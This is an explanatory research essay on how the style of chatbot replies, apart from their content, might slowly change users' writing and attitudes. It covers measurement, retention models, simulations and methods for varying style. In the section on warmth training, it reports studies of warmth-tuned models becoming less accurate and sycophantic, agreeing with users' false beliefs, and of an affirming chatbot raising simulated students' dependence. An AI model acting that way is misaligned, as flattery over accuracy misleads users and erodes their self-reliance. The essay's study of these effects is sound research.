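# Measuring the slow effects of chatbot style on populations, apart from content

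## Style, content and slow effects

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude tend to answer in a recognisable style. Researchers have begun to ask whether that style, apart from the information it carries, changes people who read it for months or years. Suppose somebody asks how long a boiled egg keeps. One chatbot replies, "A week in the fridge." Another replies, "Great question, and it's smart to check! A boiled egg should generally keep for around a week, as long as it's in the fridge. Hope that helps!" Both replies give the same fact. A single reply of either sort will hardly change anybody, but it is much less obvious what reading one sort several times a day for a year might do to the way that person writes an email, or to their patience with a friend who answers in five words.

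Many people use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure was 34% a year earlier, when the question was slightly different. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 25% of adults used one several times a week or less, 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly. Worldwide, OpenAI counts about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The number of people is probably lower, since OpenAI has acknowledged that someone with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*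 (2026).

These figures understate exposure, meaning how often and for how long a person meets a given style, because exposure also comes through text and people that a chatbot has shaped. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so somebody who has never opened ChatGPT may still read similar prose every day. Dose is how strongly a feature of style is present in each exposure. For example, a person who reads ten gushing answers gets a much larger dose of warmth than a person who reads ten curt ones.

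### What style is, and how to count it

Style is how something is said, and content is the claims, advice, arguments and positions that a reply conveys. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021), which introduced a test of how well language models capture style, uses the same broad split without entering the long debate over definitions. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written peer reviews, gives a more usable criterion, which is that a feature belongs to style if a writer can change it without fundamentally changing the core meaning. Hedging, which is wording that marks a statement as uncertain, such as "may" or "it seems", is hard to classify this way because "it may keep a week" is a slightly weaker claim than "it keeps a week". Although style and content are hard to separate, researchers can at least count features of each.

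Warmth looks like the hardest to count. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, got round the difficulty with GPT-2, an early language model that can assign a probability to any string of words. They compared how probable a text *s* is after a phrase like "The friend said" with how probable it is after a phrase like "The stranger said", and took the logarithm of the ratio:

$$T_{\text{warm}}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{The friend said } s)}{P(\text{The stranger said } s)}$$

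The full version uses four warm speakers (friend, lover, mentor, idol) and four cold ones (stranger, enemy, examiner, dictator). A score above zero means that the text sounds more like the warm speakers than the cold ones. The same formula measures human-like tone when "He said" or "She said" is in the numerator and "It said" is in the denominator. For example, "Hello!" scores positive and a string of computer code scores negative. Four annotators then rated 600 texts each, and the scores correlated with their ratings, though the annotators agreed with one another less about warmth than about human-like tone. Texts with high warmth scores also contain more "you" and shorter words, so a measured rise in warmth may partly reflect plainer vocabulary.

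Researchers usually measure hedging with a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a short one: forms of "seem" and "appear", the verbs "might", "could" and "may", adverbs such as "perhaps" and "probably", and the words "unclear" and "uncertain". Its program skips a match when "not", "never" or a similar word comes just before it. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) separated "performed" hesitancy from genuine signs of uncertainty, and found the performed kind about twice as dense in the output of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) as in writing by human experts or non-experts. Yet Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, suggested that LLMs persuade better than people partly because they express more conviction. Both can be right, because whether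 chatbots hedge more than people do depends on the task and on the word list.

Rhythm usually means variation in sentence length. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of sentence lengths (roughly, their typical distance from the average) divided by the average length. A text that alternates sentences of 10 and 30 words scores 0.5, while one that alternates 18 and 22 has the same average but scores 0.1. AI text tends to score low.

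The largest ratios between LLM and human usage are in word choice. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) cites an earlier study, *Do LLMs write like humans?*, which found that OpenAI's GPT-4o used words like "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. Grammar also differs. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays by people with essays written with LLMs, and found half as many pronouns and 33% more adjectives in the LLM essays. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that LLM texts use longer and rarer words than human texts, but that the words are easier to predict on average from those before them. Average surprisal, a standard measure of how unexpected a word is in its context, was 6.5% lower.

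Measuring verbosity requires a baseline, because some questions need long answers. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each of 304 simple prompts and counted the characters that a model produced beyond it. For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell", 13 characters. The typical excess differed by an order of magnitude across 76 models, so people's exposure to verbosity depends on which model they use. The tersest model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023. When the researchers asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it answered in one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added Jupiter's diameter and other details. Because such details are additional facts, a count of excess characters measures content as well as style.

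### Texts, habits and attitudes

Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* is typical of how the public hears about this subject. Within a few lines, it reports that published writing has become less varied, that people are using words typical of ChatGPT in conversation, and that people who don't use chatbots have begun to write like them. All three findings may be true, but they are about different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

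The most visible change is that AI-written text enters circulation. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that em-dashes, the long dashes that many readers associate with ChatGPT, rose 3.3-fold per Discussion section, adjusted for length, in medical papers on the preprint site medRxiv. Eight words that LLMs favour became more common in the papers' abstracts at the same time, and the dashes rose more in the Discussion than in the Results. A change in word-processing software would not produce this pattern. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that em-dash density in US congressional press releases more than doubled in 2025. The timing fits wider use of LLMs for drafting, but the study does not identify a cause. Even if LLMs are the cause, a press officer who pastes in a chatbot's draft may still write to friends exactly as before.

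Finding out whether the press officer has changed means examining unaided language, which is what people write or say when no AI tool supplies the words. One way it could change is through accommodation, the tendency to shift one's language towards that of a conversation partner. *Mind the Style* (2026) tested for accommodation in people who used a friendly or a direct version of the same chatbot for short, practical tasks. Their messages did not generally become friendlier, more direct or longer to match the chatbot's. Some narrower features, such as pronouns and references to time, did align, but the paper reports many language tests and treats isolated results with caution. Unscripted speech is a promising source of evidence because nobody can paste a draft into it, and words typical of ChatGPT have reportedly become more common in speech.

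People's attitudes and expectations, including how far they trust a source, how confident they feel and what a good conversation feels like to them, can change even when their language does not. *Mind the Style* allows for the possibility that a chatbot's manner alters how users judge the communication without altering how they phrase their own messages. Evidence on warmth and trust is mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews one study in which warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots, and another in which users placed more trust in an extroverted AI financial adviser although its guidance was worse. Using more than 400,000 examples of people's preferences and usage, Cheng and colleagues found that users on the whole preferred the less human-like reply.

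Asking people whether chatbots have affected them won't settle the question. In the Pew survey, the most common answer was that chatbots neither help nor hurt respondents' happiness or relationships. But someone whose idea of a good conversation has gradually changed over a year will judge their relationships by the new standard and can sincerely report no effect.

### A comparison between two worlds

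The quantity to estimate is a difference between two worlds. The same population lives in both, and its chatbots give the same facts and advice in answer to the same questions. In one world the replies are warm, long and hedged; in the other they are curt and flat. After a year, a researcher measures some trait *Y* in everybody, such as the share of hedged sentences in their unaided emails. With *c* for the shared content and a bar for the population average,

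$$\text{effect of style} = \bar{Y}(\text{warm}, c) - \bar{Y}(\text{curt}, c)$$

Every chatbot has some style, so the effect of chatbot style can only be defined relative to another specified style. Comparing people who have a chatbot with people who have none does not isolate the effect of style, because people without a chatbot also go without its content.

Nobody can observe the same population both with and without a given influence. The nearest substitute is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people to conditions by lottery. With enough people, the groups resemble each other in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them is probably due to the condition. The group that gets the alternative, or nothing, is the comparison group. Liu and colleagues ran such a trial with 888 quiz takers. They randomly assigned 354 to a chat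 partner powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to talk them into particular answers, and another 354 to a human partner with a financial incentive to do the same. The remaining 180 took the quiz alone. People went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the human 59.9% of the time. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute that gap to the partner, but not to style in particular, because Claude and the humans differed in their arguments as well as their wording. The suggestion about conviction came from an analysis of the texts rather than from the random assignment.

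Without a lottery to decide who is exposed, the usual problem is confounding, in which another factor influences both the exposure and the outcome and creates a link between them that the exposure did not cause. Age and income could both be confounders here. Gottfried and colleagues found that chatbots had reached 66% of adults under 30 and 23% of those aged 65 and over, and 66% of people with upper incomes against 41% of those with lower incomes. If users turn out to write more informally than non-users, age alone might explain the difference.

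Effect size, written *d*, scales the difference between two group averages by dividing it by the standard deviation of individuals. In Liu and colleagues' trial, the difference was 7.6 percentage points and the standard deviation was about 20, so *d* was about 0.38. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the Claude group was more compliant than roughly 65% of the people with a human partner. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly scales the gap between a model's text and a person's by how much two consecutive passages of human writing differ. Slow effects of style could easily be far smaller than 0.38. The number of people a trial needs grows with the inverse square of *d*, so detecting an effect of 0.05 takes nearly sixty times as many people as detecting one of 0.38.

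### Averages, variety and populations

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of style across people or texts, and comparing averages alone will not detect it. Suppose half of a group writes 12-word sentences and the other half writes 24-word sentences. If everyone switches to 18 words, the average stays at 18 but the variety disappears, whereas if everyone adds two words, the average rises to 20 and the variety is unchanged. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) studies variety directly, in part by having LLMs polish human-written texts. The polished versions stayed close in meaning to the originals, so any loss of variety among them would be mostly in style.

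A diverse vocabulary within each LLM text does not rule out homogenization, because the texts can still resemble one another. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* found a more diverse vocabulary in LLM texts than in human ones. But Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found that ChatGPT varied its style less than people do between kinds of text, such as encyclopaedia entries and college essays.

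A population-level effect is a change in the average or spread of a trait across a whole population, compared with what would have happened without the chatbot style. It can differ greatly from the effect on an individual. If a style shifted the 24% of US adults who use chatbots daily by a *d* of 0.2, and shifted nobody else, the national average would move by about 0.05. The change would also be uneven across age groups. Daily use is 34% among people aged 30 to 49 but 7% among those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*, so the generations could become more different even while younger people came to sound more alike.

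That arithmetic assumes no spillover, which is an effect on people who were not exposed to chatbots but deal with people or texts that chatbots have influenced. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw one of the studies that Axios describes, thinks spillover is already happening and that non-users are picking up the LLM style because it comes across as powerful writing. If so, comparing users with non-users will understate the effect, because the non-users' style has changed too.

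A population's average can also change when no individual does, because people join or leave the group. This is called a composition effect. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* guarded against it by following a fixed set of congressional offices, and the rise in em-dashes remained. But the staff of an office can still change. If an office hires a press secretary who has always liked em-dashes, its prose will change even though no individual writes differently.

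## How small influences could add up or fade

If one session with a warm chatbot makes people's own emails warmer by a *d* of 0.02, the effect is too small to matter or for an ordinary study to detect. A year of daily sessions might have a much larger effect, or about the same effect as the first session. Which of these happens depends largely on retention, the share of an exposure's effect that lasts until the next exposure.

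### Why accumulation depends on retention

Suppose each session adds δ to the effect, and a share ρ of whatever has built up survives to the next session. The effect is δ after one session, δ + ρδ after two, and δ + ρδ + ρ²δ after three. After *t* sessions the sum is

$$E_t = \delta\,\frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}$$

As *t* grows, ρ^t shrinks towards zero and the effect levels off at δ/(1−ρ). The effect keeps growing in proportion to the number of sessions only if ρ is exactly 1, so that nothing fades.

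If δ is 0.02, an invented figure, and ρ is 0.95, the effect is about 0.26 after 20 sessions and approaches 0.40, twenty times the effect of one session. If ρ is 0.5, the effect nearly reaches its limit of 0.04 in five sessions, and each later session only replaces what has faded since the one before. Two groups could therefore react identically to their first session and end up with effects that differ by a factor of ten.

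Retention also depends on the gap between sessions. If 95% of an effect survives one day, about 70% survives a week, so the ceiling is about 0.07 for someone who chats weekly and 0.40 for someone who chats daily. At that rate, the effect halves about every two weeks once the sessions stop.

All this bears directly on how large a study has to be. A common rule is that a trial needs about 16/*d*² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, planned an experiment around a *d* of 0.30 and calculated that they needed 352 people. The rule gives 178 per group, or 356 in all. For the invented example it gives:

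| What the trial measures | Effect (*d*) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| Twenty sessions, ρ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 10,000 |
| Twenty sessions, ρ = 0.95 | 0.26 | about 240 |

Running a trial for longer can thus save an enormous number of participants, but only if retention is high.

### Many authors and one chatbot

The retention formula follows a single average. To study variety, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of many authors who keep adjusting to a chatbot. It represents a style as a probability distribution over linguistic features. In the simplest case there are two features, hedged and unhedged sentences, and an author who hedges one sentence in ten has the distribution (0.1, 0.9). At each interaction, author *i* moves a fraction α of the way from the current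 style *p* towards a target *a*:

$$p_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha_i)\,p_i^t + \alpha_i\,a_i$$

Consider a writer who hedges 10% of their sentences and uses a chatbot that hedges 50% of its own. If each interaction closes 1% of the remaining gap between them (α = 0.01), the writer would hedge 10.4% of sentences after one interaction and about 48% after 300.

The model measures diversity as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over all pairs of authors. For two styles *p* and *q* with midpoint *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2,

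$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac12\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

Identical styles score 0, and styles with no feature in common score log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. An author who hedges 10% of sentences and one who hedges 50% are about 0.10 apart.

Suppose first that the chatbot never changes and that all authors have the same target. Each author's distance from the target shrinks by a factor of 1−α at every interaction, so everybody converges on one style. Thejaswi and colleagues also bound the time this takes. If one adds up the absolute differences between two distributions, the total cannot exceed 2, so after *t* interactions an author is at most 2(1−α)^t from the target, which is no more than 2e^(−αt). They show that the average divergence obeys the same limit. Diversity is therefore certain to have fallen to ε or below once

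$$t \ge \frac{\log(2/\varepsilon)}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the bound is about 300 interactions, or ten months at one a day. This is a worst-case guarantee that uses the α of the slowest author to adapt, so convergence could come much sooner. An ε of 0.1 is also a loose standard, since it is roughly the distance between the 10% hedger and the 50% hedger.

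People who like their own way of writing do not fit this picture, and the model has a version for them. Each author has a stable preferred style *r*, and the target is a mixture of that and the chatbot's style *q*:

$$a_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,r_i + \lambda_i\,q$$

Here λ is the strength of the pull to conform. An author who starts at their preferred style ends up a share λ of the way to the chatbot's. This follows from the retention formula, since the share that survives is 1−α, each interaction adds αλ of the original distance, and the ceiling is αλ/α = λ. So α determines how fast people change, and λ determines how far. If λ is the same for everyone, the gap between any two authors shrinks to 1−λ times the gap between their preferences. It closes completely only if λ is 1, however many interactions there are.

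Two further versions let the chatbot change too. In one, its developer keeps retraining a single shared chatbot on what the authors write. In the other, each author has a personalised chatbot that learns partly from that author and partly from everybody. Suppose two authors prefer to hedge 10% and 30% of their sentences, the chatbot starts at 50%, and λ is 0.25 for both. The equations then give these end points:

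| Chatbot | First author | Second author | Average | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20 |
| Shared and fixed | 20% | 35% | 27.5% | 15 |
| Shared and retrained on both authors equally | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20% | 15 |
| Personalised, two-thirds of the feedback from its own author | 11% | 29% | 20% | 18 |

The fixed chatbot shifts the authors' average hedging and narrows the gap between the two authors. The retrained one narrows the gap just as much, but its own hedging drifts to 20% and the authors' average ends where it would have been without a chatbot, so a study that tracked only the average would find no effect. Personalisation preserves more of the gap, and if each chatbot learned only from its own author, both authors would return to their preferred styles.

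Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 authors with ten features over 200 interactions, with α and λ varying from author to author. Diversity started at about 0.175. With personalised chatbots, it ended between 0.057, when all the feedback came from the whole population, and 0.171, when it all came from the individual author. Diversity dipped below its final level after about five interactions and then partly recovered, because the personalised chatbots all began with the same style and only later diverged. A study that ended during such a dip would overestimate the lasting loss of diversity.

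These results come from theorems and simulations that assume people follow the update rule, and they are not evidence that anyone does. The paper's parameter values are illustrations, not estimates, and its model leaves out colleagues, books and everything else that shapes how people write. The paper does suggest why λ might be high. Writing like the chatbot may bring rewards for clarity and polish, while part of the harm from sounding alike falls on other people who value contrast. Under the paper's assumed payoffs, writers who conform at all conform more than would be best for the group. But if nobody values distinctiveness much, the same convergence is useful standardisation.

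### Habituation, saturation and avoidance

The retention formula keeps δ constant, which assumes that the hundredth gushing reply has the same effect as the first. In longer trials of warm chatbots, people habituated, responding less and less to the same thing. Suppose δ starts at 0.02 and shrinks by 10% each session, while ρ stays at 0.95. The effect then peaks at about 0.10 after 13 sessions and falls back to about 0.02 by the sixtieth. A researcher who measured only at the beginning and the end would conclude that nothing had built up, and one who measured only at the peak might wrongly expect the effect to keep rising.

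Saturation can look similar, but it happens because people have little or no room left to change. Someone who already hedges as much as the chatbot cannot move any closer to it. The update rule of Thejaswi and colleagues has this property because each step is a fraction of the remaining distance. If a trial gives heavy users a few more weeks of the usual style and finds no change, the style may have no effect on them, or it may have had its whole effect before the trial began.

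People can also deliberately move away from a style, which amounts to a negative δ. Yakura and colleagues propose this as one explanation for why the use of "delve" in podcasts rose and then fell. They suggest that speakers may drop a word once listeners associate it with AI, to avoid sounding inauthentic. They also note that OpenAI's later models used "delve" less, so avoidance may not explain the whole decline. People seem more likely to avoid features they can easily spot, such as a particular word or dash, than features few readers will notice, such as more even sentence lengths. If so, trends in the best-known features of chatbot prose may not predict trends in the rest.

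Repetition may also strengthen an influence. According to Yakura and colleagues, repeated exposure can entrench a word in long-term memory and make a speaker more likely to produce it later. Then ρ would rise with practice while habituation lowered δ, and the formula alone doesn't determine which change would have the larger effect.

### Simulated groups

In the models so far, people don't influence each other. Yakura and colleagues simulated what happens when people copy each other and one source speaks to many of them. Their network has 2,000 speakers, each with six connections on average, mostly to near neighbours. Every speaker prefers one of two synonyms, and at the start about 10% prefer the one the chatbot favours. At each step the program picks a random speaker, who usually copies the preference of a random neighbour. With a probability of 0.5%, the speaker's preference is instead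 reset at random, again with a 10% chance of the favoured word. Without these resets, the whole network could settle permanently on one word.

After 100 rounds, the researchers added a hub that always used the favoured word and was directly linked to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers (10 to 200 of them). They compared this with a run that instead had one ordinary speaker, with the usual six connections, who also never changed words. Over 300 further rounds, the hub spread its word far more widely than the ordinary speaker did, including to speakers who had no link to the hub.

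As expected, the hub, with 200 links, has more influence than a source with six. The more useful finding is that its influence also spreads to speakers with no link to it, which shows how ordinary copying alone can cause spillover. But the size of the effect depends on assumptions. A speaker linked to the hub copies it about one time in seven, and nobody knows whether real users copy a chatbot that often. The simulated speakers also never avoid a word because of where it came from.

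Style might also change how often people come back. Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, simulated 20 students who chat, quarrel and confide in one another over 50 days. A student under enough stress turns to the chatbot with a probability equal to their "AI dependence", a number between 0 and 1, and otherwise confides in a friend or keeps the worry private. The chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered in one of six styles: affirming, listening, solution-oriented, reality-redirecting, inciting or blaming. After each exchange, a separate call to the same model, without the style instruction, estimated the changes in the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and AI dependence.

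The researchers ran all six styles and a version with no chatbot in each of ten classrooms. In every classroom, dependence ended higher with the affirming style than with no chatbot, by 0.51 on average, and self-reliance ended lower, by 0.48. The solution-oriented style did not differ consistently from no chatbot.

In the logs from one classroom, the gap opened up because an affirming reply raised a student's dependence, which made the student more likely to choose the chatbot next time. Once dependence reached 0.40, the program switched to a fixed message in which the student says that chatting with the AI is when they feel calmest. For that exchange, the second model raised dependence by almost the same amount each time, 0.42 on average, and nine of the 20 students finished with the maximum dependence and no self-reliance. Students also confided in friends about half as often as they did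 without a chatbot. When the chatbot used the blaming style, eleven students consulted it once each, their dependence dropped to zero, and they never went back.

This feedback is possible, but the retention formula leaves it out because it takes the number of sessions as given. The simulation is weak evidence about people. In it, dependence does not fade with time, and apart from further consultations, only making up with a friend lowers it, by 0.02. The simulation therefore assumes the retention that a study of real users would have to measure. The changes also have no established scale. Many of those that the second model returned were 0.3 or more, while no ordinary event among the students changes any of these variables by more than 0.15. When Tamai and Dan cut the returned changes to 30% of their size, the differences in dependence and self-reliance kept their direction, but the affirming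 style's small advantage in stress reversed. The instructions also changed content as well as style, since the affirming chatbot told students that they were not at fault and the solution-oriented one gave them advice.

### Whether small effects matter

Psychologists have argued for decades about when a tiny effect deserves attention. The classic case is from baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variance in a single at-bat, hit or no hit, comes from differences in skill between major-league batters. With an average success rate of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.025 between batters, the share is roughly

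$$\frac{0.025^2}{0.270 \times 0.730} \approx 0.003$$

or about a third of 1%. Abelson put the question to staff and graduate students in Yale's psychology department, and the median of their 61 answers was 25%. James Hanley, a biostatistician, objected in an unpublished reply drafted in 1986 that the low figure should not have seemed so paradoxical, because a single yes-or-no outcome is inherently unpredictable.

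Abelson concluded that skill matters because its effects add up. A batter comes up hundreds of times in a season, and a team needs several hits close together to score. Over 500 at-bats, skill accounts for about 60% of the variance by the same figures. David Funder and Daniel Ozer argued similarly in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019) that a correlation of 0.05 (a *d* of about 0.1) explains very little about a single event but may have real consequences over a fairly short run of events.

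A batter with a small, constant advantage gets more hits over many at-bats, even if the batter's skill doesn't grow from one to the next. The effects of chatbot style could add up in the same way without any lasting change in users. If a confident tone made users one percentage point more likely to accept a wrong answer, they would accept ten more out of every 1,000 wrong answers. A change in how people write unaided is different because it requires an effect that lasts after the chat ends, and the baseball analogy is no evidence for that kind of accumulation.

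Abelson required an effect to be reliably above zero and to have substantial potential to cumulate, conditions that people who cite the example can easily forget. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023), in *Not all effects are indispensable*, warn that psychology has moved from habitually dismissing small effects to accepting them all as potentially important. Outside the laboratory, several mechanisms probably act on an effect at once, some amplifying it and others counteracting it, so the paper asks researchers for "verifiable lines of reasoning" about both. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, a reply to an earlier defence of small effects, likewise demands evidence or at least a falsifiable argument, warning that the defence could otherwise justify any small effect.

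The sceptics have the stronger argument on chatbot style for now. Multiplying a small effect by a billion users and 365 days assumes that ρ is close to 1 and that δ never shrinks. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) point out in *Technohybridism* that studies of AI-assisted communication usually cover single sessions or limited samples, and do not explain when their effects would add up across a community.

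Retention is easier to measure over many sessions than in a single one. Suppose each session adds an effect δ of 0.02, and a fraction ρ of the accumulated effect lasts until the next session. At the start of the second session, the remaining effect would be 0.019 if ρ were 0.95 and 0.01 if ρ were 0.5, and telling those apart would take roughly 200,000 people per group. After twenty sessions, the effects would be 0.26 and 0.04. A trial with 240 people per group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect and less than a 10% chance of detecting the smaller one. A null result would therefore be evidence against strong accumulation, but it would not rule out a small effect that fades between sessions.

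## Changing a chatbot's style without changing its content

Warmer or more hedged replies usually differ from plainer ones in content too, so a study of style has to remove that difference, measure it, or count it as part of the effect. Suppose a user tells a chatbot they want to lend their brother £2,000. One version replies, "Only lend him what you can afford to lose." A warmer version replies, "It's lovely that you want to help him. Just make sure you'd be all right if the money didn't come back." The advice is nearly the same, but the warmer reply also expresses approval of the plan and makes the risk sound smaller. If people became more willing to lend money after a year of such replies, the cause might be the approval rather than the tone.

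### One message in two voices

Social psychologists met this problem when they studied attitudes to languages. If people rate an English speaker as cleverer than a French speaker, they may be responding to other differences between the speakers rather than to the language. Lambert and colleagues (1960), in *Evaluational Reactions to Spoken Languages*, avoided this with the matched-guise method. They recorded bilingual speakers in Montreal reading the same passage in English and in French, and presented the recordings as if every voice belonged to a different person. Listeners then rated each voice on traits such as intelligence and kindness. English-speaking listeners rated the English recordings higher on several traits, and French-speaking listeners did so on even more. Because the same people had read both versions, differences between speakers could not explain the gap.

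The method transfers easily to text. Researchers show readers one reply in two styles and don't reveal that both have the same source. Like the spoken version, this can't isolate the effect of a single feature. Switching languages changes accent, rhythm and the connotations of words all at once, so the ratings reflect the whole guise.

### Rewriting finished replies

The nearest equivalent for chatbots is the paired rewrite. A model writes a reply, a second step changes its tone, and researchers randomly assign each participant to read one of the two versions. Writing the content first makes it less likely to change along with the style. Some rewrites will still alter the content, so the design depends on checking that both versions mean the same thing.

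One common check uses a program that turns each version of a text into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* used this kind of check and found its polished texts close in meaning to the originals. But two texts can score as very similar even when one has lost a "not" or a caveat. A stricter check is to list every claim in each version and compare the claims. Even that can miss a change of emphasis, such as the smaller-sounding risk in the reply about the brother.

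Human checks are better but expensive, so researchers tend to check few texts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style and told it to preserve their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They compared a random 50 rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 were faultless, the sample could not rule out errors in up to about 6% of the rewrites, or roughly 200 replies.

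### Prompts, training and activations

A paired rewrite suits a single reply, but for a conversation researchers usually want a model that produces the style by itself. The easiest way to get one is a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "Be warm and supportive" that the developer places before every conversation. But the model composes a new answer under that instruction, so its advice can change along with its tone. Imai and Nakamura (2026) explain in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* that language models learn which words go together in real texts, so an instruction to change one concept may also change others that usually accompany it. In human writing, supportive language often accompanies agreement.

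Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples until it produces the desired style without an instruction. But the researchers control only the examples. The model generates both the content and the style of its answers to new questions, and it may have learned more from the examples than the researchers intended.

A third approach changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. Researchers run the model on many warm replies and many curt ones, average the activations *h* at one layer for each set, and subtract one average from the other. While the model writes, they add a multiple α of the resulting "steering vector" *v*:

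$$v = \bar h_{\text{warm}} - \bar h_{\text{curt}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A larger α usually gives a warmer reply, so researchers can set the dose much more finely than with a written instruction. Kirk and colleagues used steering vectors this way in a trial lasting several weeks. But *v* contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of replies. If the warm examples also agree with the user more often, adding *v* will push the model towards agreement. A large α can also make the output less accurate or less coherent.

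Content is hard to remove from such numbers, even when developers try. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, examined two published tools that convert a sentence into numbers meant to capture its style. They applied the tools to simple sentences, half about food and half about drink, and then tried to predict the subject from the style numbers alone. The predictions were 97% accurate with one tool and 96% with the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers had trained both tools to separate style from content, a step that is missing from the subtraction that produces a steering vector.

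### Warmth training and accuracy

The best evidence of leakage comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who fine-tuned five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, one of Qwen and one of Mistral) on their rewritten replies. Warmth, measured with the friend-versus-stranger score from *HumT DumT*, rose most during the first two passes through the data, so they compared the version of each model saved at that point with the original. The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

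The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points, from original error rates of 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average rise on any of the four sets. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and to 11 when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

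The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives an example of the change in its summary of the study. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models confirm that the idea is a hoax, but a warmer model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. General damage from the extra training seems unlikely, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama on the knowledge test. The warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending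 on the model and test condition. Fine-tuning alone is therefore unlikely to explain the warm models' extra errors, though the cold and warm rewrites may differ in more than warmth. System prompts with the same warmth instructions caused smaller and less consistent increases in errors, but these still reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama when users stated false beliefs.

The extra errors would add up over a long trial. Someone who asked a warm model ten factual questions a day would get about 270 more wrong answers in a year than someone who asked the original, if their questions resembled the test questions. A difference between the two groups at the end of the year could then come from the warmth, the errors or both. Newer models may lose less accuracy, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of adding warmth reduces it. Researchers can measure the loss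 in their own chatbots by running both versions on the questions that participants actually ask. They can also reduce the problem by having one model settle the answer and another restyle it, but they would then have many more rewrites to check.

### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

Researchers who cannot control style can try to subtract its influence afterwards. The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The votes feed a leaderboard. Long replies full of headings and bullet points tended to win, which raised the suspicion that some models ranked highly because of presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced "style control" in *Does style matter?* (2024) to deal with this. Each model *i* has a strength θ, and the probability that model A beats model B is

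$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_k \beta_k z_k)}}$$

Here *z* is the difference between the two replies in length, or in the number of headings, lists or bold phrases, and β is how strongly that feature sways voters. The regression estimates the θs and βs together from all the votes, and the adjusted leaderboard ranks models by θ. If β for length were 0.25 and two models were equally strong, the model whose reply was one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time. In the actual data, length mattered far more than any kind of formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

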